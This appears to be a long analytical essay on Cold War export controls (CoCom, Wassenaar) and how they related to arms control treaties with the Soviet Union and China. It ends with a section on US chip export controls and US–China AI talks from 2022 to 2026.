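Reagan gave his motive for loosening controls on China in NSDD-75, his White House directive on the Soviet Union. He noted China's support against Soviet expansion and said the United States should try to make a reconciliation between Beijing and Moscow less likely. He then continued a policy of "substantially liberalized technology transfer" to China, including sales of military equipment. China and the Soviet Union were both communist and had nuclear weapons, but the United States had an arms treaty in force only with the Soviet Union, the country from which Reagan wanted to withhold more technology.

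China's technical weakness may explain part of the difference. The Office of Technology Assessment thought China would find it hard to turn foreign technology into sophisticated weapons. Britain, for example, had transferred the technology for its Spey jet engine, but the Chinese military factory never managed to make it successfully. Selling to a country with such problems is less risky. But China had been even weaker in the 1950s, when the embargo was strictest. The Office also pointed out that by the 1980s, any gain in Chinese defensive strength was likely to worry Moscow more than Washington.

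China made some promises about weapons while it was seeking technology. During negotiations over civilian nuclear cooperation, it joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, accepted the agency's safeguards, and declared that it would not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. In 1991 the United States sanctioned China for transferring missile technology to Pakistan. The following year, China agreed to observe the original guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among exporting countries to restrict missile sales. These promises suggest that access to technology could be a useful bargaining tool, but they concerned what China supplied to others and did not limit its own nuclear forces.

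On 4 June 1989 the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. According to the U.S. House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*, CoCom then stopped relaxing controls specifically for China. Congress also barred American commercial satellites from flying on Chinese rockets unless the president declared a launch to be in the national interest. These steps did not restore the old embargo, since the Green Line survived and presidents made 13 such declarations over the following decade. The massacre changed how Western governments saw the Chinese leadership, but it did not make China's nuclear forces more dangerous.

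### The cuts of 1990 and 1991

The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, which removed the reason for CoCom's ban on exceptions for Moscow. That July, the other sixteen members of CoCom outvoted the United States to allow more machine tool sales to Poland and Hungary, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). The United States, now alone in opposing the change, could still block it.

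Even so, at CoCom's annual high-level meeting on 25 and 26 October 1989, the members agreed only to keep streamlining the controls, as a British minister told Parliament (Hansard 1989). The meeting took place almost seventeen months after the INF Treaty came into force and two weeks before the Berlin Wall fell.

In January 1990 President George H. W. Bush ordered a full review in secret instructions, the White House's *COCOM Policy towards Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union* (1990). He wrote that the military threat from the Warsaw Pact was changing and that the threat from Eastern Europe in particular appeared to have diminished. He wanted the intelligence agencies to find out whether the new coalition and non-communist governments there still helped Soviet spies obtain Western technology. He did not mention an arms treaty, and because the instructions were secret, he had little diplomatic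 reason to leave one out if it had shaped his thinking.

On 2 May Bush proposed replacing the industrial list with a much shorter "core list", which officials would write from scratch and confine to goods essential to the West's military lead. His press secretary described the aim as "higher fences around fewer goods" in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Modifications of Export Controls* (1990), although the British government told Parliament that the core list was a British idea (Hansard 1990). CoCom agreed to the core list on 6 and 7 June. The members also deleted 30 of the industrial list's 120 categories, effective 1 July, and another eight soon afterwards.

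The new rules for computers brought the Soviet Union closer to the terms China already had. Under Bush's proposal, firms could freely sell any controlled country a computer that processed up to 275 million bits per second, half the level of the China Green Line. Civilian buyers could expect favourable treatment for machines up to the Green Line.

CoCom agreed on the core list on 23 May 1991. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Multilateral Export Controls* (1991) said that the new list halved the existing controls, which had been cut by 33 per cent the year before. The two cuts together left about a third of the original list. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Ease High-Tech Ban Against Soviets* reported that the goods released from control included most 32-bit microprocessors and all dynamic memory chips.

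The Bush administration still wanted to withhold the most important technology. It argued that the core list would preserve the gap between Western and Soviet-based weapons, and that the recent war against Iraq had shown how much this gap mattered. Bush and Gorbachev were then ten weeks away from signing START I, so the administration clearly did not think the treaty made all export denial unnecessary.

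### START I and the end of CoCom

START I took much longer to complete. Negotiators began work in 1982, and Bush and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 31 July 1991. After the Soviet Union broke up that December, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan agreed in May 1992 to take over its obligations under the treaty, and all but Russia promised to give up nuclear weapons. Ukraine took the longest to settle its terms, which delayed the treaty's entry into force until December 1994.

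| Date | Export controls | Nuclear arms control |
|---|---|---|
| June 1988 | | INF Treaty enters into force |
| October 1989 | CoCom agrees to continue streamlining | |
| June 1990 | CoCom makes the first large cuts and agrees to write a core list | |
| May 1991 | CoCom settles the core list | |
| July 1991 | | Bush and Gorbachev sign START I |
| September 1991 | The core list takes effect | |
| May 1992 | CoCom stops treating Hungary as a controlled country | Four former Soviet republics accept START I |
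| 31 March 1994 | CoCom dissolves | |
| 5 December 1994 | | START I enters into force |
| September 1996 | The Wassenaar Arrangement takes effect | |
| December 2001 | | Both sides complete the START I cuts |

CoCom made its first large cuts thirteen months before the signing of START I and dissolved eight months before the treaty took effect. START I and the INF Treaty outlasted CoCom by at least fifteen years. If mutual limits had replaced denial, one would expect the limits to have come into force first.

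However, a treaty can influence policy before anyone signs it. Days before CoCom met in June 1990, Bush and Gorbachev discussed a treaty on conventional forces in Europe in Washington. They called it the "indispensable foundation for new European relationships" in the White House's *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. Such a treaty was more relevant to the embargo than START I, because NATO had turned to technology denial to make up for its smaller conventional forces. The countries concerned signed it in November 1990, between CoCom's two rounds of cuts, so it may have affected the second round. Fitzwater did not mention it in 1991, but he cited "a changing strategic situation", which is vague enough to include it.

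The best evidence that arms control affected export controls comes from Britain in 1992. CoCom was setting up a forum to encourage reforming countries to introduce their own export controls in return for easier access to Western technology. According to NonPro Archive's *Page 156 from FCO 177-654* (2023), a summary of a British Foreign Office paper, the British government wanted to start with modest changes in procedure. It would support further relaxation as countries adopted effective export controls, became more democratic and made progress on arms control agreements. The American position was similar or somewhat more cautious.

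For these countries, arms control was one of several conditions for easier trade. American law reflected the same idea. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) lists the factors a president had to consider in deciding which countries to control, including a country's record of compliance with nuclear weapons agreements. But CoCom had already made its largest cuts by 1992. The British condition also came with demands for political reform, so it does not show how much arms control mattered on its own. The Americans opposed inviting China to the forum, arguing that it was not undergoing major reform. They had not required democratic reform before giving China favourable treatment in the 1980s, when it was useful against Moscow.

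### Allies, exporters and the spread of technology

Bush was also under pressure from his allies. American officials hurried to finish the May 1990 proposal because they feared that CoCom might collapse if they delayed, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). *Controls Still Needed on High Technology Exports to the U.S.S.R* (McLaughlin, 1990), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, adds that members of the West German parliament had proposed abolishing CoCom the year before. In Washington, IBM, Digital Equipment and AT&T were lobbying for looser controls. On 6 June, as CoCom's delegates met in Paris, the House of Representatives voted by 312 to 86 to ease the controls further than Bush wanted.

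This pressure probably made the cuts deeper and faster, but it was not new. Wallerstein and Snyder write that industry and the allies had built a strong case for reform by early 1987, before the Toshiba affair ended any serious chance of it under Reagan. Exporters had wanted much the same thing for years, so their wishes cannot explain why they succeeded in 1990, after the revolutions in Eastern Europe had weakened the argument against loosening controls.

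Members of Congress added a political condition of their own, amending the House bill to forbid any easing of controls on the Soviet Union until Moscow opened negotiations with Lithuania, which had declared independence in March. McLaughlin instead wanted the West to relax controls only as Moscow reduced its military spending and capabilities, and he pointed out that it still had some 30,000 nuclear warheads. CoCom cut its controls without waiting for those reductions.

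The spread of technology made some controls pointless. Fitzwater noted in 1990 that personal computers were readily available around the world. This explains well which goods CoCom released first, but not why different countries received different terms. Bush proposed selling Eastern Europe modern fibre-optic equipment, with safeguards, while keeping it from the Soviet Union. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia could qualify for easier treatment if they ended all intelligence cooperation with Moscow and guaranteed civilian use. CoCom gave East Germany temporary and much looser rules because it was about to unite with West Germany. The technology was equally widespread in each case, but the buyers' political ties differed.

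Arms control may still have contributed indirectly. The INF Treaty improved relations between the superpowers, and Gorbachev might have been less willing to let the Eastern European governments fall if he had still felt threatened by American missiles in West Germany. START I may have reassured Washington that a more open trade policy was safe. These effects are plausible but hard to separate from those of Gorbachev's reforms, the Soviet economic crisis and the protests in Eastern Europe. CoCom's caution in October 1989 suggests that an arms treaty and better relations with Moscow were not enough to persuade its members to make large cuts to export controls.

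Arms control was neither necessary nor sufficient for looser export controls. China received easier terms without an arms control treaty, while the Soviet Union faced tighter controls for most of the 1980s even though the ABM Treaty was in force. In both cases, export controls followed Washington's political relations with the country more closely than they followed limits on its weapons.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

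CoCom's members agreed in December 1991 on how a country could leave the list of embargoed destinations, and Hungary was the first to do so. In late 1993 the Clinton administration proposed dissolving CoCom. The official reason, as quoted by the U.S. House Select Committee, was the end of the Cold War. Clinton wanted a new organisation that would keep weapons and sensitive technology from countries such as Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Libya, bring Russia into the system of export controls, and stop American exporters from losing sales to less restricted competitors.

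The allies had no replacement ready when CoCom dissolved on 31 March 1994. They kept using its lists, but each government decided for itself what to license. The replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, took effect in September 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. Its list differed little from CoCom's 1993 list, but no member could veto another's exports. The members named no target countries in writing, although an American official said they had agreed orally to target Iran, Iraq, North Korea and Libya.

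CoCom's closure ended the joint embargo on Moscow, but some national controls remained. In the late 1990s the United States still listed both Russia and China as countries subject to national security export controls, even though Russia was by then its partner in Wassenaar and START I.

China's experience after 1994 fits the political explanation less well. Its relations with Washington were worse than before Tiananmen, yet the United States greatly relaxed its controls on computers, semiconductors and the machines that make them. From 1995 American companies could sell fairly powerful computers to civilian buyers in China without an individual licence. The spread of technology and pressure from exporters probably mattered more in these years, because Western governments no longer had a common enemy to unite them. At one Wassenaar meeting, only the United States opposed raising the threshold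 for controlled computers. Congress then tightened the American rules for high-performance computers again in its defence legislation for 1998. China still had no treaty with the United States limiting its nuclear forces.

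## The Cold War cases compared

The deepest cuts to the embargo before 1990 came in the 1950s, when no treaty limited either side's nuclear weapons. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* includes two researchers' count of the items on CoCom's list, pieced together from published national lists and private interviews. The list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. A review in 1954 cut it from 265 items to 170, and another in 1958 cut it from 181 to 118. Each removed about 35 per cent. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed the cuts to the end of the fighting in Korea, some easing of tension with Moscow, and European governments' desire for a narrow definition of "strategic" so that they could trade.

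By August 1965 the list had grown back to 161 items, and then it changed little. It had 156 items in September 1969, two months before the SALT talks opened, 151 in September 1972 and 149 in March 1976. If mutual limits had replaced denial, the list should have shrunk after SALT I came into force, but it lost only two items in three and a half years.

### Lists and exceptions

The industrial list grew again in the 1980s, from 101 entries in 1980 to 125 in 1985, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard 1987). The munitions and atomic energy lists barely changed, so the three together rose from 145 entries to 170. The longer American list had 240 entries in 1987 by the National Academies' count. Some of these were catch-all categories for products that nobody had classified yet.

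The number of entries is a crude measure of how strict an embargo is. A single entry covered computers of very different power, and by the late 1970s most changes in a review only updated the technical descriptions. An unchanged list could also cover more trade as ordinary commercial goods became more advanced. According to Wallerstein and Snyder, American firms exported about $62 billion of dual-use manufactured goods under individual licences in 1985, roughly 40 per cent of the country's manufactured exports.

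The effect of détente is easier to see in the exceptions. The table gives the figures the Office of Technology Assessment collected, in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. They cover sales to all the controlled countries, including China.

| Year | Exceptions approved | Value of exceptions | Value of computer approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | – | 11 | – |
| 1969 | – | 19 | – |
| 1970 | – | 62 | – |
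| 1971 | – | 56 | 21 |
| 1972 | – | 124 | 66 |
| 1973 | – | 106 | 80 |
| 1974 | 1,243 | 119 | 120 |
| 1975 | 1,646 | 185 | 147 |
| 1976 | 884 | 162 | 123 |
| 1977 | 836 or 886 | 214 | 168 |
| 1978 | 1,035 | – | – |

The value of exceptions rose almost twentyfold in ten years, while American consumer prices rose by about 80 per cent. Computer approvals rose eightfold between 1971 and 1977. The computer figures are inconsistent with the totals (in 1974 computers alone exceed the total for all exceptions), so they show a trend but not computers' share of exceptions.

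The increase only partly matches the timing of arms control. The value of exceptions more than tripled in 1970, two years before SALT I, and doubled in 1972, the year of the signing. In 1976 the number of approvals fell by almost half, although SALT I was still in force and the SALT II negotiations were continuing. Trade with the East was also growing, so the number of exceptions might have risen even if CoCom had not changed its standards.

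American firms made about half of the successful requests for exceptions, although Washington had the strictest reputation in CoCom. They led the world in computers, which were among the goods most likely to need an exception. In 1977, the American government objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused. In the 1950s, exceptions also helped the president keep sending aid to allies. The Battle Act might have required him to stop aid to an ally over a sale, but Washington's agreement to the sale in CoCom gave him grounds to continue the aid.

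### The timeline, scored

Replacement predicts that denial falls when a treaty arrives and stays low while the treaty lasts. If the two policies are substitutes, a treaty makes denial less valuable, so a sensible government should put less effort into denial than it would at the same level of hostility without a treaty. If they are complements, it should put in more. The last column of the table shows which claim each period fits best, without yet accounting for other events.

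| Years | Strategic arms control | Export denial | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–53 | None | List more than triples | No test |
| 1954–58 | None | Two cuts leave 118 items | No test, but shows that controls could loosen without a treaty |
| 1959–68 | None | List grows back to about 160 | No test |
| 1969–75 | SALT talks; Interim Agreement and ABM Treaty from 1972 | List steady, exceptions rise steeply | Substitutes |
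| 1976–79 | Both sides observe SALT I and sign SALT II | Fewer but larger exceptions; the 1979 Act turns to know-how | Complements, if anything |
| 1980–86 | ABM Treaty in force; SALT II unratified but largely observed until 1986 | No exceptions for Moscow; industrial list grows | Against replacement |
| 1987–88 | INF Treaty | List shrinks, enforcement tightens | Unclear |
| 1989–91 | INF Treaty in force; START I signed in July 1991 | CoCom cuts the industrial list to about a third | Substitutes, but the cuts came before START I |
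| 1992–94 | START I awaits ratification and the Ukrainian settlement | CoCom dissolves | Replacement, but after the Soviet collapse |

No single claim fits every period, and even within 1987 and 1988 the answer depends on what one measures, because export denial became both narrower and stricter. *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*, a press report on CoCom's Versailles meeting soon after the signing of the INF Treaty, described an American plan for each member to raise its penalties, hire more inspectors and share intelligence on suspicious traders. In January 1988 CoCom also set up a working group to bring members' licensing and enforcement up to a common standard, according to the National Academies.

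Washington was also closing gaps outside CoCom. Between July and December 1987 it gave new licensing privileges to Sweden, Finland, Switzerland, Singapore and Austria in return for their help in controlling exports, and that year it also signed an understanding with South Korea. The agreement with Switzerland dealt with an old weakness, since Swiss firms had been the reason for approving the Bryant grinders in 1972. The Toshiba affair accounts for much of the urgency in 1987, but some of this work had begun by June 1986, when Switzerland received its first privilege.

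One case contradicts the claim that export denial and arms control were substitutes. Reagan dropped the pledge to observe SALT II in May 1986. If they were substitutes, fewer limits on Soviet missiles should have made denial more valuable and controls stricter. Instead, eight months later the administration lifted its controls on oil and gas equipment. That equipment had little to do with missiles, however, so the case is weak evidence about the rest of the embargo.

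### Why the cases do not yield an estimate

The periods can also be sorted by whether hostility between the superpowers was rising or easing.

| | Hostility rising | Hostility easing |
|---|---|---|
| No strategic arms treaty | 1949–52: list grows from 86 items to 285 | 1954–58: list falls from 265 items to 118 |
| A treaty in force | 1980–85: the three lists grow from 145 entries to 170, and exceptions for Moscow stop | 1972–75: exceptions grow from $124 million to $185 million; 1990–91: CoCom cuts the industrial list to about a third |

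Export controls tightened when hostility rose and loosened when it eased, with or without a treaty. The level of hostility therefore predicts the direction of export policy better than the existence of a treaty does.

The sizes of the changes do not show whether treaties reduced the demand for denial. The list more than tripled in the tense years without a treaty and grew by 17 per cent in the tense years with one, but CoCom was writing its first list in 1949 and so had far more to add. The reviews of the 1950s had also removed the items that were easiest to give up. With only one or two episodes in each box, a comparison cannot separate these differences from the effect of a treaty.

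A statistician would write the relationship as

D = α + βT + γH + u,

where D is the strictness of denial, T is 1 when a treaty is in force and 0 otherwise, H is the level of hostility and u is everything else. A negative β would suggest substitutes and a positive one complements. Leaving out H would make β too low, because hostility raises denial and also makes treaties less likely. That error would make the policies look like substitutes even if neither affected the other.

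Including H does not solve the problem. Arms control changed in an important way only about five times, in 1972, 1980, 1986, 1988 and 1991, and hostility was usually changing at the same time. SALT I also improved relations for a while, so holding H fixed would remove part of the treaty's effect on export policy. Even a good estimate of β would describe how much effort governments put into denial, which indicates the value of denial only if they chose sensibly.

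The measurements are also poor, partly because CoCom was secretive. Published figures for approvals in 1977 differ by 50. There was also an "information void" about how American controls worked, so the National Academies needed special permission for their consultants to read the Commerce Department's licence files for *Balancing the National Interest* (1987).

### Four explanations of coexistence

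Many accounts describe a division of labour in which treaties limited numbers and the embargo protected quality. This fits the outcome fairly well but is a weak explanation of why Washington kept both policies. For the explanation to hold, officials must have tightened controls on precision equipment because a treaty had fixed the number of launchers. The licence for the Bryant grinders, granted less than three months after SALT I, is strong evidence against this, as is the fact that the embargo began more than twenty years before there was a ceiling on missiles.

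Officials could do this kind of analysis. Before CoCom's meeting in June 1990, President Bush had the Joint Chiefs of Staff study how better access to Western technology would affect the Soviet military's most important missions. The National Academies report that the study figured prominently in the first American proposal for a core list. A similar study in 1972, asking which exports mattered more now that launchers were frozen, would be good evidence for the division of labour. The surviving record of that year instead shows the government loosening controls to improve relations.

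The political climate is a simpler explanation. The best evidence is CoCom's refusal of exceptions for Moscow in the 1980s. International Business-Government Counsellors' *National Security and Foreign Policy Export Controls* (1990), a consultants' paper for the National Academies, describes this refusal as a reaction to the invasion of Afghanistan rather than a judgment about the military risk of each sale. In 1985 Congress wrote the American part of the policy into law and cited the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner two years earlier, which had no bearing on whether a particular machine tool was dangerous.

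But the political climate explains changes in the two policies better than it explains their coexistence. The embargo continued through détente, with CoCom's list almost the same length in 1976 as in 1969, and Reagan kept seeking a missile treaty in the early 1980s while he tightened controls. The events of 1987 also count against this explanation, because the allies strengthened enforcement while relations with Moscow were improving.

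Export denial and arms control may have coexisted without a plan if different people ran them, since those who ran export controls did not need to know what the missile negotiators were doing. CoCom's delegates were mid-level diplomats and technical specialists. The founders had set up a ministerial group above them to settle broad policy, but it soon stopped meeting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. In Washington, the Commerce Department issued licences for dual-use goods, and the American staff for CoCom's list reviews tended to disperse between reviews. Congress renewed the export laws in 1969, 1974, 1977, 1979 and 1985, mostly on its own timetable.

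President Carter's handling of a computer sale to the Soviet news agency TASS fits this account, because he used trade to punish Soviet conduct and kept the missile talks separate. In July 1978 he refused the American firm Sperry-Univac a licence to sell the computer, as part of his response to the Soviet treatment of dissidents, while his diplomats went on negotiating SALT II. He reversed the decision in April 1979, but a French firm eventually got the contract.

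The case for separation would be weaker if senior officials regularly traded one policy against the other, and there is some evidence that they did. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) reports that State Department officials at times favoured easing technology controls to encourage Moscow to accept arms control. It does not name a negotiation in which this happened, but those officials saw a connection between the two policies. The separation was weaker still at the top of the government. NSDD-75 covered both policies, and Richard Perle, who led the Pentagon's campaign for tighter export controls, also helped to shape the zero proposal for INF missiles. Separate administration probably explains the routine decisions better than the large ones.

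A domestic bargain could also have kept both policies alive, if sceptics of arms control tolerated it because they had won tighter export reviews. The obvious candidate is a 1974 amendment associated with Senator Henry Jackson, SALT's best-known critic in Congress, which gave the Secretary of Defense a formal role in reviewing exports to communist countries. It is distinct from the Jackson-Vanik amendment of the same year, which made normal trade terms for the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration. The review power became important in the 1980s, when the Defense Department created an office to exercise it, largely on the initiative of Perle, who had once worked for Jackson. By 1987 the department dominated the security side of licensing.

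The evidence for a bargain is still thin. Congress approved SALT I two years before the 1974 amendment, and SALT II came five years after it. Sceptics of SALT I are known to have won other concessions. Jackson persuaded Congress to ask for equal limits in any future treaty, and Laird got money for new weapons. Jackson opposed SALT II despite the tighter reviews, and in 1982 he was still calling the export control system "a shambles". Wallerstein and Snyder, who follow export policy from one law to the next, describe no such bargain. A letter or vote count showing that a senator accepted a treaty in return for stricter licensing would change this assessment. Without one, it is more likely that distrust of Moscow led the same people to want strict export controls and to dislike arms control.

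Separate administration and the political climate together explain most of the Cold War record on export denial and arms control. Officials could run the two policies for years without comparing them, and then a crisis such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan changed both at once. The policies may still have divided the labour in practice, since an embargo can protect a technological lead under a treaty even if nobody planned it.

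### How well denial worked

How much the two policies could affect each other depends on how much export denial delayed Soviet technology. Suppose the delay was between zero and five years, both with and without a treaty. The interaction is the difference between those two delays, so it can be at most five years in either direction. It would reach five years only if denial caused the full five-year delay in one case and no delay in the other.

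Lind and Mastanduno doubt that CoCom achieved much after the 1960s. They argue that control lists tend to grow, and that longer lists are harder to enforce and give allies more reason to defect. Soviet civilian and military industries used the same technologies, so officials kept finding more to control. Presidents added restrictions to punish Soviet conduct. Members of Congress publicised sales that seemed to have helped the Soviet army, which made licensing officials cautious. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

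Counts of the items on CoCom's list support the claim about growth for the Korean War, 1958 to 1965 and the early 1980s. But the reviews of 1954 and 1958 cut the list sharply, and its length barely changed between 1965 and 1976. The argument works better if "growth" means the amount of trade that the controls covered, which increased as civilian electronics overtook military electronics. Loosening controls on China also added to CoCom's workload and made it harder to enforce controls on the Soviet bloc. By 1985 applications to sell advanced goods to China were slowing CoCom's reviews, and one official complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Red Tape Snarls High-Tech Trade* that the allies could no longer focus on the Soviet bloc.

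Leakage is the stronger part of their case. In 1963 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, set up a branch called Directorate T to acquire Western technology. By the early 1980s it had about a thousand agents doing this worldwide, including a hundred at the embassy in Tokyo. John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. The figure may also be a sign that controls were working, because a country that can buy a machine openly does not need to steal it. Stolen equipment also tends to arrive late and without training or spare parts.

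Lind and Mastanduno also cite exceptions as a leak and say there were thousands each year under détente. The Office of Technology Assessment's figures are lower, with a peak of 1,646 approvals in 1975. The number of approvals alone also doesn't show how permissive CoCom was. In 1976 it approved 84 per cent of requests by number but only 36 per cent by value. It approved $162 million worth and refused $24 million, while applicants withdrew another $187 million. A few very large deals may explain the low share by value that year, since CoCom approved about two-thirds by value in 1977. Other firms presumably never applied because they expected a refusal.

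Other assessments are more favourable, and Lind and Mastanduno report several of them. They think CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow embargo of militarily important goods. Philip Hanson, in a leading study of how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology, judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it slowed progress. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics added about two to five years to the American lead.

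The Pentagon estimated that the total American lead in microelectronics was ten to twelve years in the mid-1970s. If this estimate and Mountain's are both right, controls accounted for between a sixth and a half of that lead. The Pentagon also found that Soviet acquisitions had reduced the lead to between four and six years by the mid-1980s. It wanted stricter controls, so it had reasons to stress both how much they could achieve and how much technology had leaked.

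Its cost figures have the same problem. The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cites a 1985 Pentagon report, which estimated that technology losses cost Western defence budgets $20 billion to $50 billion a year. The Pentagon's estimates of what free access would have cost the United States are much lower, at $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion a year. Taken together, the figures would mean that the technology CoCom failed to stop did more damage than the technology it stopped would have done. The comparison is loose, because the first figure covers all Western defence budgets and the second covers only the American one.

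Soviet industry also used Western technology poorly, which makes it harder to judge how much the embargo itself held the country back. Factory managers risked missing their production quotas if they stopped to install a new process. Copying a Western plant took so long that the copy was outdated by the time it was ready. Hanson found that an influx of Western equipment into the chemical industry left the Soviet Union dependent on further imports. One group of plant managers made their British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it told workers to use both hands, which way to turn it and how many times. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet economic system held the country back more than CoCom did.

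If they are right, the Soviet Union would have lagged in many fields even without an embargo, and denial added less to Western security than the size of the technological gap suggests. Denial probably had the most effect on equipment that Soviet factories could put to use quickly and could not easily buy elsewhere. The propeller machines may have been an example. For most other goods, the interaction between denial and arms control was probably small, whether they were substitutes or complements.

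## Chip controls and AI talks between the United States and China, 2022–2026

As of December 2026, the United States restricts the sale of AI chips to China and talks to the Chinese government about the dangers of AI, but no agreement limits either country's computing power. The United States therefore has a developed policy of export denial towards China but only the beginnings of arms control.

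### Rules and reversals

The Biden administration introduced the present chip controls in October 2022. Exporters needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse, to sell China the machines for making advanced chips. They also needed one for AI chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market in AI chips, responded by selling China versions with slower connections. The administration closed this gap in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new rules. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make much of the chipmaking equipment, added their own controls in 2023, but the allies have no standing body like CoCom to agree a common list.

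President Trump kept most of these restrictions and banned the H20 early in his second term, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). He reversed the ban within months in return for a share of the revenue. By December 2025 AMD, another American chipmaker, had licences to sell some of its MI308 chips to China and was prepared to pay the US government 15 per cent, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). Such payments give the government a financial interest in sales it is supposed to screen.

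Trump made a larger concession with the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip that the Biden administration had blocked. He let Chinese customers buy it case by case. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, later released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 advanced AI chips, including H200s and AMD processors, to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). Nobody has shown how many of these chips arrived. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to the region in the three months to October, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

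Trump's general rule is to sell China chips that are no longer the best. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that on 20 November 2026 he said he wanted only "older chips" to go there and would accept sending none. He also suggested that China might buy Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, in two or three years, once Nvidia had something better. Washington treated computer exports much the same way during the Cold War, when it raised the permitted speed in 1974 and again in 1990. Such a rule is meant to keep the buyer a certain number of years behind, but it lets the buyer's absolute capability grow.

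A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip may still be able to rent time on one in a foreign data centre. On 16 November the Commerce Department began to close this route with the newest control, which requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

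### Three bills in Congress

Congress is close to tightening the controls by law. Eastland reports that by early December, congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence act. Congress has passed that act every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on the final version.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad |
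| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict more of the tools that companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan can sell to China |

Under the MATCH Act, American officials would first negotiate with the allies and then apply American controls to foreign companies. In the 1982 dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline, Reagan applied such controls without negotiating first, and the allies resisted. Negotiating first may avoid the same resistance. But the allies would know that Washington meant to impose the controls anyway, and the Dutch company ASML still expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China.

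The Chip Security Act addresses a problem that arose with the Kama River computer, whose seller refused to monitor it. A tracking device would show where a chip is without employees on site, but not what the chip is computing. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia weakened that objection at the end of November, when it said it would require foreign companies that rent out computing power on its chips to install software that can locate the chips.

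The bills' opponents argue that denial encourages competitors. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them that way. He expects chip buyers to turn away from American suppliers too. The comparison is more convincing for third countries, where customers can choose between American and Chinese suppliers, than for China, where looser controls would slow domestic chipmaking only if companies were free and willing to buy American chips. At the May 2026 summit in Beijing, China did not respond to American overtures that included the H200 chip, according to Mint's *As America and China swap roles in their great power rivalry*.

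### What China can make for itself

Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The former congressman's column gives these figures without a source. TrendForce, a market research firm, expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 per cent of China's AI server market this year, and the foreign share to fall from 34 per cent to 21 per cent.

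Market share is a poor measure of how far China has caught up, because Chinese suppliers gain share whenever Washington keeps a better American chip out. Approvals published by Mast show that in six months the Commerce Department approved about one and a half times as many chips as Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026, which suggests that American chips could still add substantially to China's supply. The comparison is rough, because some approved chips may never have been delivered and chips differ greatly in performance.

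Trump has defended sales by arguing that if Americans do not sell chips to the Chinese, "they'll make them themselves". Nixon's officials used a similar argument for the Bryant grinders in 1972, when the alternative supplier was Swiss. In this case the alternative supplier is China itself, so an embargo on chips alone would leave it free to make replacements. The MATCH Act is meant to prevent this by restricting the machines that make chips. In 1976 the Bucy report also recommended giving controls on manufacturing technology priority over controls on finished products.

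### How the AI talks began

Official AI talks between the United States and China go back to the meeting of Presidents Biden and Xi in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. Officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed that people, rather than AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

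Fortune (2025) reported that Xi named AI as a possible area of cooperation when he met Trump in South Korea in October 2025. The two leaders agreed to a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May and said the two countries should promote AI development and improve AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang wrote that the visit brought "no major breakthroughs" in the wider technology dispute.

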